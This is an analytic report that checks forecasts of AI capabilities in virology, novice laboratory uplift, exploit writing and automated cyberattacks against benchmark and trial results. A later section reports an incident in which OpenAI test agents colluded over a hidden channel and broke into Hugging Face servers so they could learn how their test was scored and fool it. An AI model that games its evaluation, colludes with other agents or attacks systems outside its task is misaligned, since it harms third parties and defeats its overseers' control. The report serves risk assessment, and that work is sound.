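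The first model known to have reached the top team's standard is o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute likewise writes in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* that AI reached some of the milestones in the months after the survey. But OpenAI had already announced o3 in December 2024, so the ability may have existed inside the company while people were still answering. The best earlier candidate is OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December 2024, just as the survey was starting. It scored 35%, according to *Biological weapons development*, a TakeoverBench page that tracks test results. If the best team would have scored no higher than o1 on the same questions, AI had reached the milestone before almost anyone answered the survey.

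TIME reported that respondents did not know that Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and a co-author of the survey, was testing AI on this ability. They are therefore very unlikely to have seen how current models scored on the test. They also had no score for a team of virologists, because the researchers measured the teams only after the survey. To name a date, respondents had to guess how good the best team was, how good AI already was and how fast it was improving. Someone who was right about the pace of AI progress could still have given a date years too late by assuming that a team of virologists would get 80% of the questions right.

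Many respondents would probably have given earlier dates had they known that o1 already beat 89% of individual virologists, the share AI Frontiers reports. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody ran the survey both with and without that information. The result is still useful to planners, who often have to rely on experts who are no better informed. It is weaker evidence of how well experts would forecast after seeing current scores.

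Some specialists may also have had little first-hand experience of the models. After finishing the test, SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether a model that matched their own performance would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but when asked whether they used language models in their work, all said no. These virologists did not take the survey, but many of the experts who took it worked in similar laboratories.

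### The second milestone

The institute thinks AI has likely also reached a second milestone, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats. This claim is weaker than the one about virologists, for which the researchers measured both the teams and the model on the VCT. The institute's summary of the study gives no score for the long-form questions and no comparison with people, so "likely" seems to be the researchers' own judgement.

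Answers to long-form questions are also harder to judge, because a grader has to decide how much of the important content is in several paragraphs of text. Graders may disagree, or overlook a missing step in a fluent answer. Calling performance "strong" also requires a pass mark, ideally based on how specialists do on the same questions. An outsider would need the questions, marking scheme, pass mark and model's scores to confirm the result, and some of this material may be too sensitive to publish.

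The institute writes that AI had reached "some" of the capabilities soon after the survey. By its own account, it measured one of these and thinks the other is probable. A record of forecasts should therefore list the VCT result as resolved and leave the other open until someone publishes a comparison. Even if AI did reach both early, two cases from one survey would not alone show that experts generally expect AI capabilities later than they arrive.

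### Scores since April 2025

Models have continued to improve on the VCT. The scores below for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 come from SecureBio, and those for o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 from TakeoverBench. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which tested the model without Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold.

| Test-taker | Release | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
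| Individual virologists, in their own specialities | – | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | about 54% |

In another 2026 assessment, SecureBio found that an unreleased model scored higher on the VCT than any model it had previously tested. If o3 was level with the best team, models that score four to ten percentage points higher than o3 very probably outperformed that team. The forecast was therefore years too late, even if AI had to outperform the best team and not just match it.

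The table lists only high scorers, so progress looks smoother than it was. TakeoverBench gives 31% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 28% for GPT-4.5, both released in February 2025. Someone who tested only those two models that month would have concluded that AI was getting worse at virology, yet o3 matched the best team two months later. A developer's newest model is not always its best at a particular task, which is another reason to test several models on a fixed schedule.

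The improvement also began long before the survey. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold between those dates, and o3 scored about twice as high as experts did. Justen ran each model ten times on each benchmark, so o3's lead on these questions is unlikely to be due to chance. A forecaster who had these figures in early 2025 could have extended the trend, but Justen did not publish them until May.

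Refusals make recent scores harder to interpret. SecureBio also had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that did not refuse questions, because OpenAI had turned off the external safeguards and the model did not show the refusals that developers normally train into models. In its assessment of the unreleased model, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions on two related biology tests.

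Developers still use the VCT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists it among the evaluations for chemical and biological risks. Sharing a test makes it easier to compare models from different companies, but the more widely the questions circulate, the more likely some are to end up in training data. That would inflate the newest scores more than o3's. And if some of the official answers are wrong, a model that always gave the best advice would never score 100%. Both problems make the rise from 44% to 54% harder to interpret. Neither much weakens the evidence against the original forecast, since o3 took the test about when SecureBio first published its results.

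### What a written test leaves out

SecureBio left general methods of molecular and cell biology out of the VCT, along with the most hazardous material. The questions don't test whether someone can obtain materials, keep cells alive or carry out a delicate procedure without contamination. They also include a clear description of the problem, written by a specialist who knew which details to include. A beginner may not notice that an experiment has failed, or may photograph the wrong thing.

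SecureBio agrees that asking a good troubleshooting question takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner to the points where most people become stuck. The VCT's questions cover those points. This argument is plausible for problems that someone can put into words, but less convincing for manual skills, which people mostly acquire through practice.

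A written test can also understate what AI makes possible, because the model answers each question once, whereas a person in a laboratory can describe what happened next, send another picture and ask again. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can enable people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level, but on tasks done on a computer. When Active Site tested novices at the laboratory bench, AI helped them less than forecasters had expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

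## Checking forecasts of AI help to novices in the laboratory

The median forecaster predicted that 27% of the novices with access to AI in Active Site's trial would complete three core laboratory tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the novices who had just the internet.

### How the trial worked

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to two groups, as they describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. One group of 76 could use the web, with AI tools blocked. The other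 77 could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, which had matched the best team of virologists on the VCT. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

The three core tasks represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth (cell culture), join pieces of DNA into rings called plasmids (molecular cloning) and get human cells to produce a harmless virus. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

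The organisers made some things easier than they would be for someone working alone. They supplied the equipment and materials, and they kept the tasks separate, so a person who passed all three had not made a virus from start to finish.

### What nine successes can show

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed all three tasks. These numbers are so small that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

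Hong and colleagues assumed from pilot simulations that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. A trial of 150 people would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But far fewer people finished, which made the trial less sensitive. If AI had doubled a novice's odds, raising the chance of success from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

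The trial is much better evidence about how many novices with AI could finish. If each novice had a 27% chance of finishing, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. The median forecast was clearly too high for these novices, these models and this amount of time.

### Single tasks and partial progress

The organisers also set a warm-up task, measuring small volumes of liquid with a pipette, and an extension task, measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that completed each task.

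| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance. If AI had no effect, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI and 63% of those without completed the task, a significant difference. This last result deserves some caution, because several comparisons will often include one that looks significant by luck, and because different kinds of people may have dropped out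 of each group.

Many participants made progress without finishing. Hong and colleagues divided the four longer tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed every step except the last one in cloning. The steps are not independent, so this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. If more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to lead at every later step too. An analysis of how far each person got put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

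The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after low success rates had weakened their main one, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned from the start. It is still probably the best single summary of the trial, and it suggests a modest benefit.

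### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group of novices would complete all three core tasks. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
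| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

For the internet group, the superforecasters' median was very close to the result. The overall median of 12% was not clearly wrong, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time. The virologists' 30% was far too high. For the AI group, all the medians were too high. Even a true rate of 16%, the superforecasters' median, would produce four or fewer successes in only about one trial in 280.

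It is less clear that forecasters overestimated how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. Dividing the medians gives a factor of 2.25 for all respondents, 2 for the superforecasters and 1.3 for the virologists, all within the trial's confidence interval. The virologists' factor matches the statistical model's estimate for the core tasks. In percentage points, however, the forecasts were too high. The medians imply that AI would add 15, 8 and 10 points for the same three groups, while the upper end of the trial's interval is only 6.9. These comparisons are rough, since the median of one answer divided by the median of another need not match any one person's forecast.

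When planning the trial, the organisers assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. But they assumed that 59% would succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, and only 18% and 12% did. After the trial ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because they had given participants too little DNA to reach the original mark. That change cannot explain why the forecasts were too high, since lowering the mark could not have reduced the number of successes.

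### How firm the ranking is

Superforecasters came first, biosecurity experts second and virologists last. There were only 17 virologists, so a few different answers could have moved their median a long way. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the groups with t-tests, which estimate how often chance would produce gaps as large as those observed if the groups did not differ. The strongest result was for the virologists' forecasts of the AI group, where the p-value was 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison of superforecasters with all the experts gave p-values of 0.24 for the AI group and 0.73 for the internet group, which is almost no evidence of a difference. A t-test compares means, so a few very high answers from superforecasters could hide a real gap between the medians.

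The institute also redrew its sample at random many times, allowing the same person to appear more than once, to test whether the order of the medians held. The order stayed the same in more than 75% of the redraws. The institute calls the ordering robust, which seems a little too strong because the order may have changed in up to a quarter of the redraws.

A broader measure gives the superforecasters more support. The institute scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the best 15 respondents were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If group membership made no difference, we would expect about six superforecasters and three virologists. However, all 12 questions were about the same trial, in which few novices succeeded, so the scoring favoured anyone who generally gave low numbers. The virologists would have looked best if 35% of the AI group had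 finished.

### Large gains at a computer

Another study using models from the same period, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI helped novices a great deal. It tested 57 people on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each, with or without AI. Some of these tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

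AI multiplied novices' average accuracy by about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of the accuracies. On the VCT, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, while experts scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the written results come from just ten novices. The best model working alone often outscored the novices with AI. On one test of molecular biology, the model scored 49% and the novices 25%.

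Laboratory work takes hands-on skill that computer tasks don't, but this mainly explains why so few people succeeded in the laboratory, not why the results on AI's help differed. Suppose a beginner has a 20% chance of making a sound plan with the internet and an 80% chance with AI, and then a 25% chance of carrying out a sound plan. AI would raise the chance of success from 5% to 20%, a fourfold gain, even though poor hands-on skill makes success rarer in both groups. The trial's confidence interval rules out a gain that large, so AI must have improved the novices' plans by much less than in this example.

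One likely reason is that people could already learn the laboratory tasks well from the internet. Growing cells and joining DNA are standard techniques with many free guides and videos, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The VCT, by contrast, leaves out questions that non-experts could answer by searching online, so AI had a lot of room to help. The computer study offers some support for this explanation. AI brought no gain in only one set of problems, a virology design task for which the researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with it 53%. However, the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that task, which makes the comparison less reliable.

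### Bad advice and unpractised hands

The AI's advice was also often wrong. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a study of the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. It concentrates on an early part of the cloning task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. This part can be done entirely on a computer, and AI might have been expected to help with it.

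The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, and 12 of them made both plasmids correctly. Many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and used those at the bench, so their failures do not necessarily show a lack of laboratory skill. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempts. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, a respectable rate for beginners. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice.

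If all 60 people who requested any materials had received good advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the cloning task, or 32% of the AI group. But only 14 of the 77 people in that group succeeded at virus production, so no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks. To reach the median forecast of 27%, AI would also have had to help more people produce the virus.

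Specialists disagree about how much protection hands-on skill provides. Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for the part of that skill that people learn by practice and struggle to put into words. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so security specialists should not rely on attackers' inexperience. The cell culture results partly support them. Keeping cells alive requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise when they look unhealthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it without a teacher or AI. The virus production results suggest that hands-on skill does provide protection, although a determined person could spend much longer than eight weeks of half-days.

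The novices may also have used AI poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model find the fault. More training might help, but it is hard to say how much, because Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did better at cell culture.

### What a repeat might find

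Three months after the first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute told respondents the results of Active Site's trial and asked what would happen if Active Site repeated it with newer models. The median forecast among the 65 who answered was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%. Respondents may have adjusted their forecasts too far towards the one result they had just seen. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better.

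Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial, but it does not appear to have published results from a repeat by early December 2026. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors calls for new trials about every six months, because developers released four leading models while the first was running. That trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four people over a year, though the author expects later ones to be quicker.

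A repeat of the same size would be a poor test of the new forecasts. If novices with AI really had a 7% chance of finishing, luck alone could produce a result from about 1% to 13% in a group of 77. If the true rates by 2030 were 11% with AI and still 6.6% without, the organisers would need about 500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking forecasters about single tasks as well would be cheaper than running a trial that large, especially for cell culture, where enough novices succeed for a trial of 150 people to be more informative.

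## Checking forecasts of exploit writing and automated attacks

Forecasters seem to have underestimated how soon AI would help hackers, although they overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. In mid-2025, Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would let moderately skilled hackers write exceptionally powerful attack code, and the median answers fell between 2029 and 2032. By April 2026, Anthropic had a model that could do much of this work by itself, but nobody appears to have run the study that would show whether AI lets moderately skilled hackers write such code.

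### What the survey asked

Halstead and Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, mainly to estimate the damage that AI-assisted computer worms could do. A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself. It often gets into each computer using an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

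They call an exploit elite if it has four properties. It works without the victim doing anything, such as opening an email or visiting a website. It lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine remotely, and it gives the attacker at least administrator-level control. It also works against software on more than 10 million systems.

Very few people can write such code. Halstead and Righetti put its market price at around $10 million. The attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya, the two major worms of 2017, relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had leaked. By a preliminary count, defenders caught attackers using nine elite exploits between 2020 and 2025, all developed by spyware companies or states.

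Halstead and Righetti's Elite Exploit Uplift milestone is met when a study finds that access to frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. A moderately skilled hacker is broadly capable in computer security and can spend several weeks and up to $10,000 on an attack. The survey's rough estimate is that 10,000 to 100,000 people fit this description. If a quarter of them could write elite exploits, 2,500 to 25,000 people would have an ability that now belongs to states and a few companies.

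The full definition places the study at the end of 2025 because the survey included questions about damage in 2026. A judge would have to ignore that date, because it makes no sense in a question about when AI will reach the milestone.

Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts took part in the first wave, in July and August 2025, although two experts answered only a shortened version. Halstead and Righetti ran a second wave in December 2025 and January 2026, partly to let people revise their answers after Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that relied heavily on AI. They did not repeat the timing question, so nobody knows whether that news changed the respondents' forecast dates.

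### The median dates

Halstead and Righetti give two sets of median dates for the milestone and do not explain the difference. Their summary gives 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, while their chapter on current and future models gives 2032 and 2030. The one-year gap hardly matters for judging the forecasts, but it helps to say which set a quoted date comes from.

The experts' median is also uncertain. If all eight answered this question and were a random sample of their profession, the range from the second-earliest answer to the second-latest would contain the profession's median about 93% of the time. They were a convenience sample, so that figure may not hold.

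The medians still imply some chance of AI reaching the milestone early. Someone who gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2029, and assumed the same chance each month until then, would have put the chance of it happening by early December 2026 at about 19%. With even odds by the end of 2032, the chance would be about 12%. The same method gave only 1% to 3% for the virology milestone, so even if AI had clearly reached Elite Exploit Uplift by now, the forecasting error would have been less surprising than the one for virology.

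### From two exploits to 181

At the time of the first wave, AI was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. In June 2025, an AI system called XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard at HackerOne, a company through which software makers pay people to report flaws. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

Opus 4.6 was still poor at writing exploits. Anthropic asked it to exploit a set of flaws that it had found in the Firefox browser, and it produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000. A security specialist who saw that result in early March 2026 would have had little reason to think that a forecast of 2029 was too late.

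Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a repeat of the Firefox experiment with the new model, which produced working exploits 181 times and got partial control in 29 more attempts. Anthropic had not specifically trained Mythos to do this, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

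Mythos's 181 successful exploits include repeats, because the researchers had it try the same flaws many times. They don't give the exact number of attempts for either model, so readers can't calculate success rates. They also tested the models on a copy of one part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that normally stops an attacker who has taken over a web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

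Two harder tests appeared soon afterwards. ExploitGym contains 898 flaws from widely used software, and ExploitBench contains 41 from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report results for both models in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, working exploits in repeated attempts | 2 | 181 |
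| ExploitGym, flaws exploited as intended (of 898) | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, flaws that gave full control of V8 (of 41) | 0 | 21 |

On ExploitGym, Mythos succeeded about ten times as often as Opus 4.6, a much smaller ratio than the Firefox result suggests. It failed on more than four-fifths of the tasks, although each attempt was limited to two hours and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. The testers had switched off some of the software's usual defences, which made the remaining tasks easier. ExploitBench kept V8's sandbox in place, and Mythos was the only model tested that could reliably escape it.

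### The milestone clause by clause

In both benchmarks, the model is given a known flaw and has to write an exploit for it. The definition of Elite Exploit Uplift specifies who must produce an exploit, what kind of exploit it must be, and how long they have. The public evidence covers some of these requirements much better than others.

| Part of the definition | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
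| The victim does nothing | Mythos exploit for a FreeBSD file server | Met |
| The attacker runs code remotely | The same FreeBSD exploit | Met |
| The attacker gets an administrator's control | The FreeBSD exploit, and eight exploits for Windows | Met |
| The software runs on over 10 million systems | Exploits for Windows and major browsers | Met, but separately |
| One exploit has all four properties | None published | Not shown |
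| The hackers are moderately skilled and work alone | Anecdotes about engineers at Anthropic | Not tested |
| A quarter of them succeed | None | Not tested |
| They need at most three months | Mythos wrote some exploits within a day | Not tested on such hackers |
| They have access to frontier AI | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to vetted organisations only | Depends on the reading |

The FreeBSD exploit comes closest to being elite. It gives a remote attacker complete control without any action by the victim, but the FreeBSD operating system runs on only a small fraction of the world's servers. The eight Windows exploits work on far more machines, but they give extra privileges to an attacker who already has access to the computer, so a worm could not use them to get in.

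The lack of a published elite exploit is weak evidence that Mythos could not write one, because Anthropic may have one that it has not described. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found, and Anthropic was keeping the details of the rest secret so that attackers could not use them.

The definition also doesn't clearly require the flaw to be new. Halstead and Righetti say the exploit in Sasser, a 2004 worm, should plausibly count as elite, even though Microsoft had released a fix before the worm appeared. Many people take days or weeks to install a fix, and in the meantime attackers can study the fix to find the flaw it corrects. Anthropic found that Mythos, working from such fixes, wrote exploits for 18 of 21 Windows flaws that Microsoft had disclosed over two months, and finished the first within 31 minutes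 of the fix becoming available.

If the right kind of flaw appeared in popular software, a hacker with such a model might therefore have an elite exploit while more than 10 million machines were still vulnerable. Working backwards from a fix would be much easier than discovering a new flaw. But one version of the definition says the hackers must "find vulnerabilities and write elite exploits", so the organisers of a study would have to decide whether this method counts as finding one.

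### The people in the definition

Carlini and colleagues report that engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos to find flaws that would let an attacker run code remotely, left it working overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. These engineers had less security training than the hackers in the definition, so the result suggests that expertise matters much less than it used to. But Carlini and colleagues don't say how many engineers tried and failed, or whether any of the exploits were elite. The engineers also had knowledgeable colleagues and the resources of an AI company.

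Cost would probably not stop a moderately skilled hacker. Starting from known flaws, Mythos wrote one complex exploit for the Linux operating system in less than a day for less than $2,000. Looking for new flaws costs more. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost just under $20,000, about twice the budget in the definition, and found several dozen problems. The most serious would let an attacker crash a machine but not take it over.

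A proper study would have to be fairly large. If five of 20 hackers succeeded, the observed rate would be 25%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 9% to 49%. If 25 of 100 succeeded, the interval would still run from 17% to 35%. The successful hackers would have code that could break into millions of computers, so the organisers would need to keep the work on isolated machines and report every flaw to the software's maker.

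Using old flaws that software makers fixed years ago could make the study safer, but a model may have read about them during training. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos to exploit some known Linux flaws, it occasionally referred to published instructions. Such a study would therefore probably overstate what hackers could do with a new flaw.

### Why the authors stop at "conservative"

Halstead and Righetti do not think AI has reached the milestone, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards. Their test is stricter than the definition's wording, which requires only that study participants have access to frontier AI. If Anthropic gave 100 hackers an unrestricted model in a secure building and 25 succeeded, the study would satisfy the definition even though no criminal could use the model.

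The stricter reading comes from the survey's risk estimates, for which respondents assumed that anyone could download the model and run it without safeguards. Such models are called open-weight because the developer publishes their weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A respondent who considered when a capable model would be openly available, as well as when one would first exist, might reasonably have given a date a year or more later. The medians don't show how many respondents did this.

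The authors write that the forecasts "now appear conservative", meaning that the dates were probably too late. They have good reasons not to make a stronger claim, because they had not examined Mythos's exploits in depth and Anthropic's results came from expert teams with large computing budgets. But they say it is difficult to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos, without safeguards, would meet the definition.

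The experts' median of 2031 or 2032 is probably too late. It implies that AI would need about five more years to close the remaining gap, after going from two working Firefox exploits to 181 in about two months. The superforecasters' median of 2029 or 2030 is easier to defend, especially if the milestone requires an open-weight model. The question is still open, but AI systems had met most of the technical requirements separately by April 2026.

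### Models since April 2026

Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported in November that the latest version of Mythos was better at finding flaws. Claude Fable, the version for the general public, has strong safeguards against hacking.

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues forecast that models as capable as Mythos would become widely available within six to twelve months, or between late November 2026 and late May 2027. They did not define "widely available", which might include a model that anyone can use through a company's website, with safeguards. The stricter reading of Elite Exploit Uplift requires a model that people can download and use without safeguards. If such a model appears by May 2027, the obstacle that Halstead and Righetti identify will have disappeared about two years before the earliest of their medians.

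*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes tests in which one leading model carried out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. It concludes that models elsewhere in the world are quickly catching up. The results also depended on scaffolding, so a hacker with a slightly weaker open-weight model and good scaffolding might do better than the model's test scores suggest.

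Some people called October 2026 "Black October" because so many critical flaws were disclosed that month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reports that people saw it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. His best guess is that much of the activity comes from defenders, who have put more people and money into finding and fixing flaws. The disclosures fit the evidence that AI is very good at finding flaws, but they do not show that moderately skilled hackers can write elite exploits.

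Attacks could provide more direct evidence. Halstead and Righetti found no elite exploit since 2020 that they could trace to a lone hacker of moderate skill. If investigators began tracing several a year to such hackers, that would be strong evidence, though late, that AI had passed the milestone, even if nobody had run the study.

### Official forecasts of automated attacks

Governments have also forecast how much of an attack AI could carry out without people. In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency for computer security, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC wrote that the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks is unlikely to 2027" and that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop".

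ISMS.online, a company that sells security compliance software, reported the NCSC's forecast slightly differently, writing that such an attack was unlikely "before 2027". That wording excludes 2027, while the NCSC's "to 2027" could include some or all of it. The NCSC also did not define "advanced" or "fully automated", so careful readers could disagree about whether an attack had proved the forecast wrong.

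The agency was more specific about probability, using the UK intelligence community's standard scale, on which "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%. It also warned that technical surprise was likely.

The NCSC's record on other questions was good. In January 2024, it wrote that more advanced uses of AI in hacking were unlikely before 2025, and little public evidence contradicts this. In the 2025 assessment, it expected AI's most important effect to be on finding and exploiting flaws. It was also almost certain that AI would shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attacks, which was already only days. The Mythos results fit both judgements, although they come from tests rather than criminals' attacks.

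The forecast about automation was tested within six months. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. Booz Allen describes this as the first large-scale espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. The NCSC's forecast held because skilled attackers were still involved, though they did much less than many readers of the assessment would have expected.

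By June 2026, official warnings were much more urgent. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. Less than three weeks later, AI agents broke into a company nobody had told them to attack.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability on ExploitGym in July 2026. Each agent was supposed to work alone, in an environment cut off from the internet. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and some of these agents began to look for ways to cheat. They targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they thought its systems might hold information about the test.

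METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents worked together. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a system OpenAI had provided for installing software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and shared what they learned. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task but took part anyway.

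According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used previously unknown flaws and login details accidentally left on the public internet. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator control over several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

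Most of the evidence for how far the agents got comes from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine. They relied heavily on AI to read them, and they warn that the AI was often unreliable. The counts may therefore be somewhat wrong, but small errors would not change the conclusion that hundreds of agents carried out the attack without human direction.

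This looks like the kind of attack the NCSC had called unlikely. People started the test, but nobody chose Hugging Face as a target or guided the agents through the attack. The agents got from an isolated environment to control of another company's servers, which required them to find new flaws and combine them. Human attackers also use exposed login details, so the agents' use of them does not necessarily make the attack less advanced. The break-in came 14 months after the forecast and more than five months before 2027, so the result is the same whether the forecast is read as "to 2027" or "before 2027".

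A better defence of the NCSC is that its assessment was about threats from states and criminals, and no criminal could have staged this attack in the same way. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI had also turned off the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had launched tens of thousands of agents. The break-in proves that AI could carry out such an attack, but not that hostile groups could use it to do so. Booz Allen mentions reports from August 2026 that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous hacking tools against several government organisations in Asia. If investigators publish the details, that case may settle whether hostile groups can carry out such attacks.

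Even if the break-in counts, a single case does not show that the NCSC's probability was unreasonable, since events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. The agency's statement that skilled attackers would need to remain in the loop is harder to defend, because it gave no probability for it. A company that took the statement literally might have planned only for attacks that moved no faster than people can make decisions.

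## Scoring forecasts of test scores and danger ratings

Forecasts with numbers and short deadlines are much easier to score than a judgement such as the NCSC's. Binksmith and colleagues ran a forecasting survey for AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public. Around the start of 2025, respondents forecast how well AI would do on five tests by the end of the year, and whether OpenAI would raise each of four danger ratings. All of these questions now have answers except the one about the persuasion rating, which the organisers voided.

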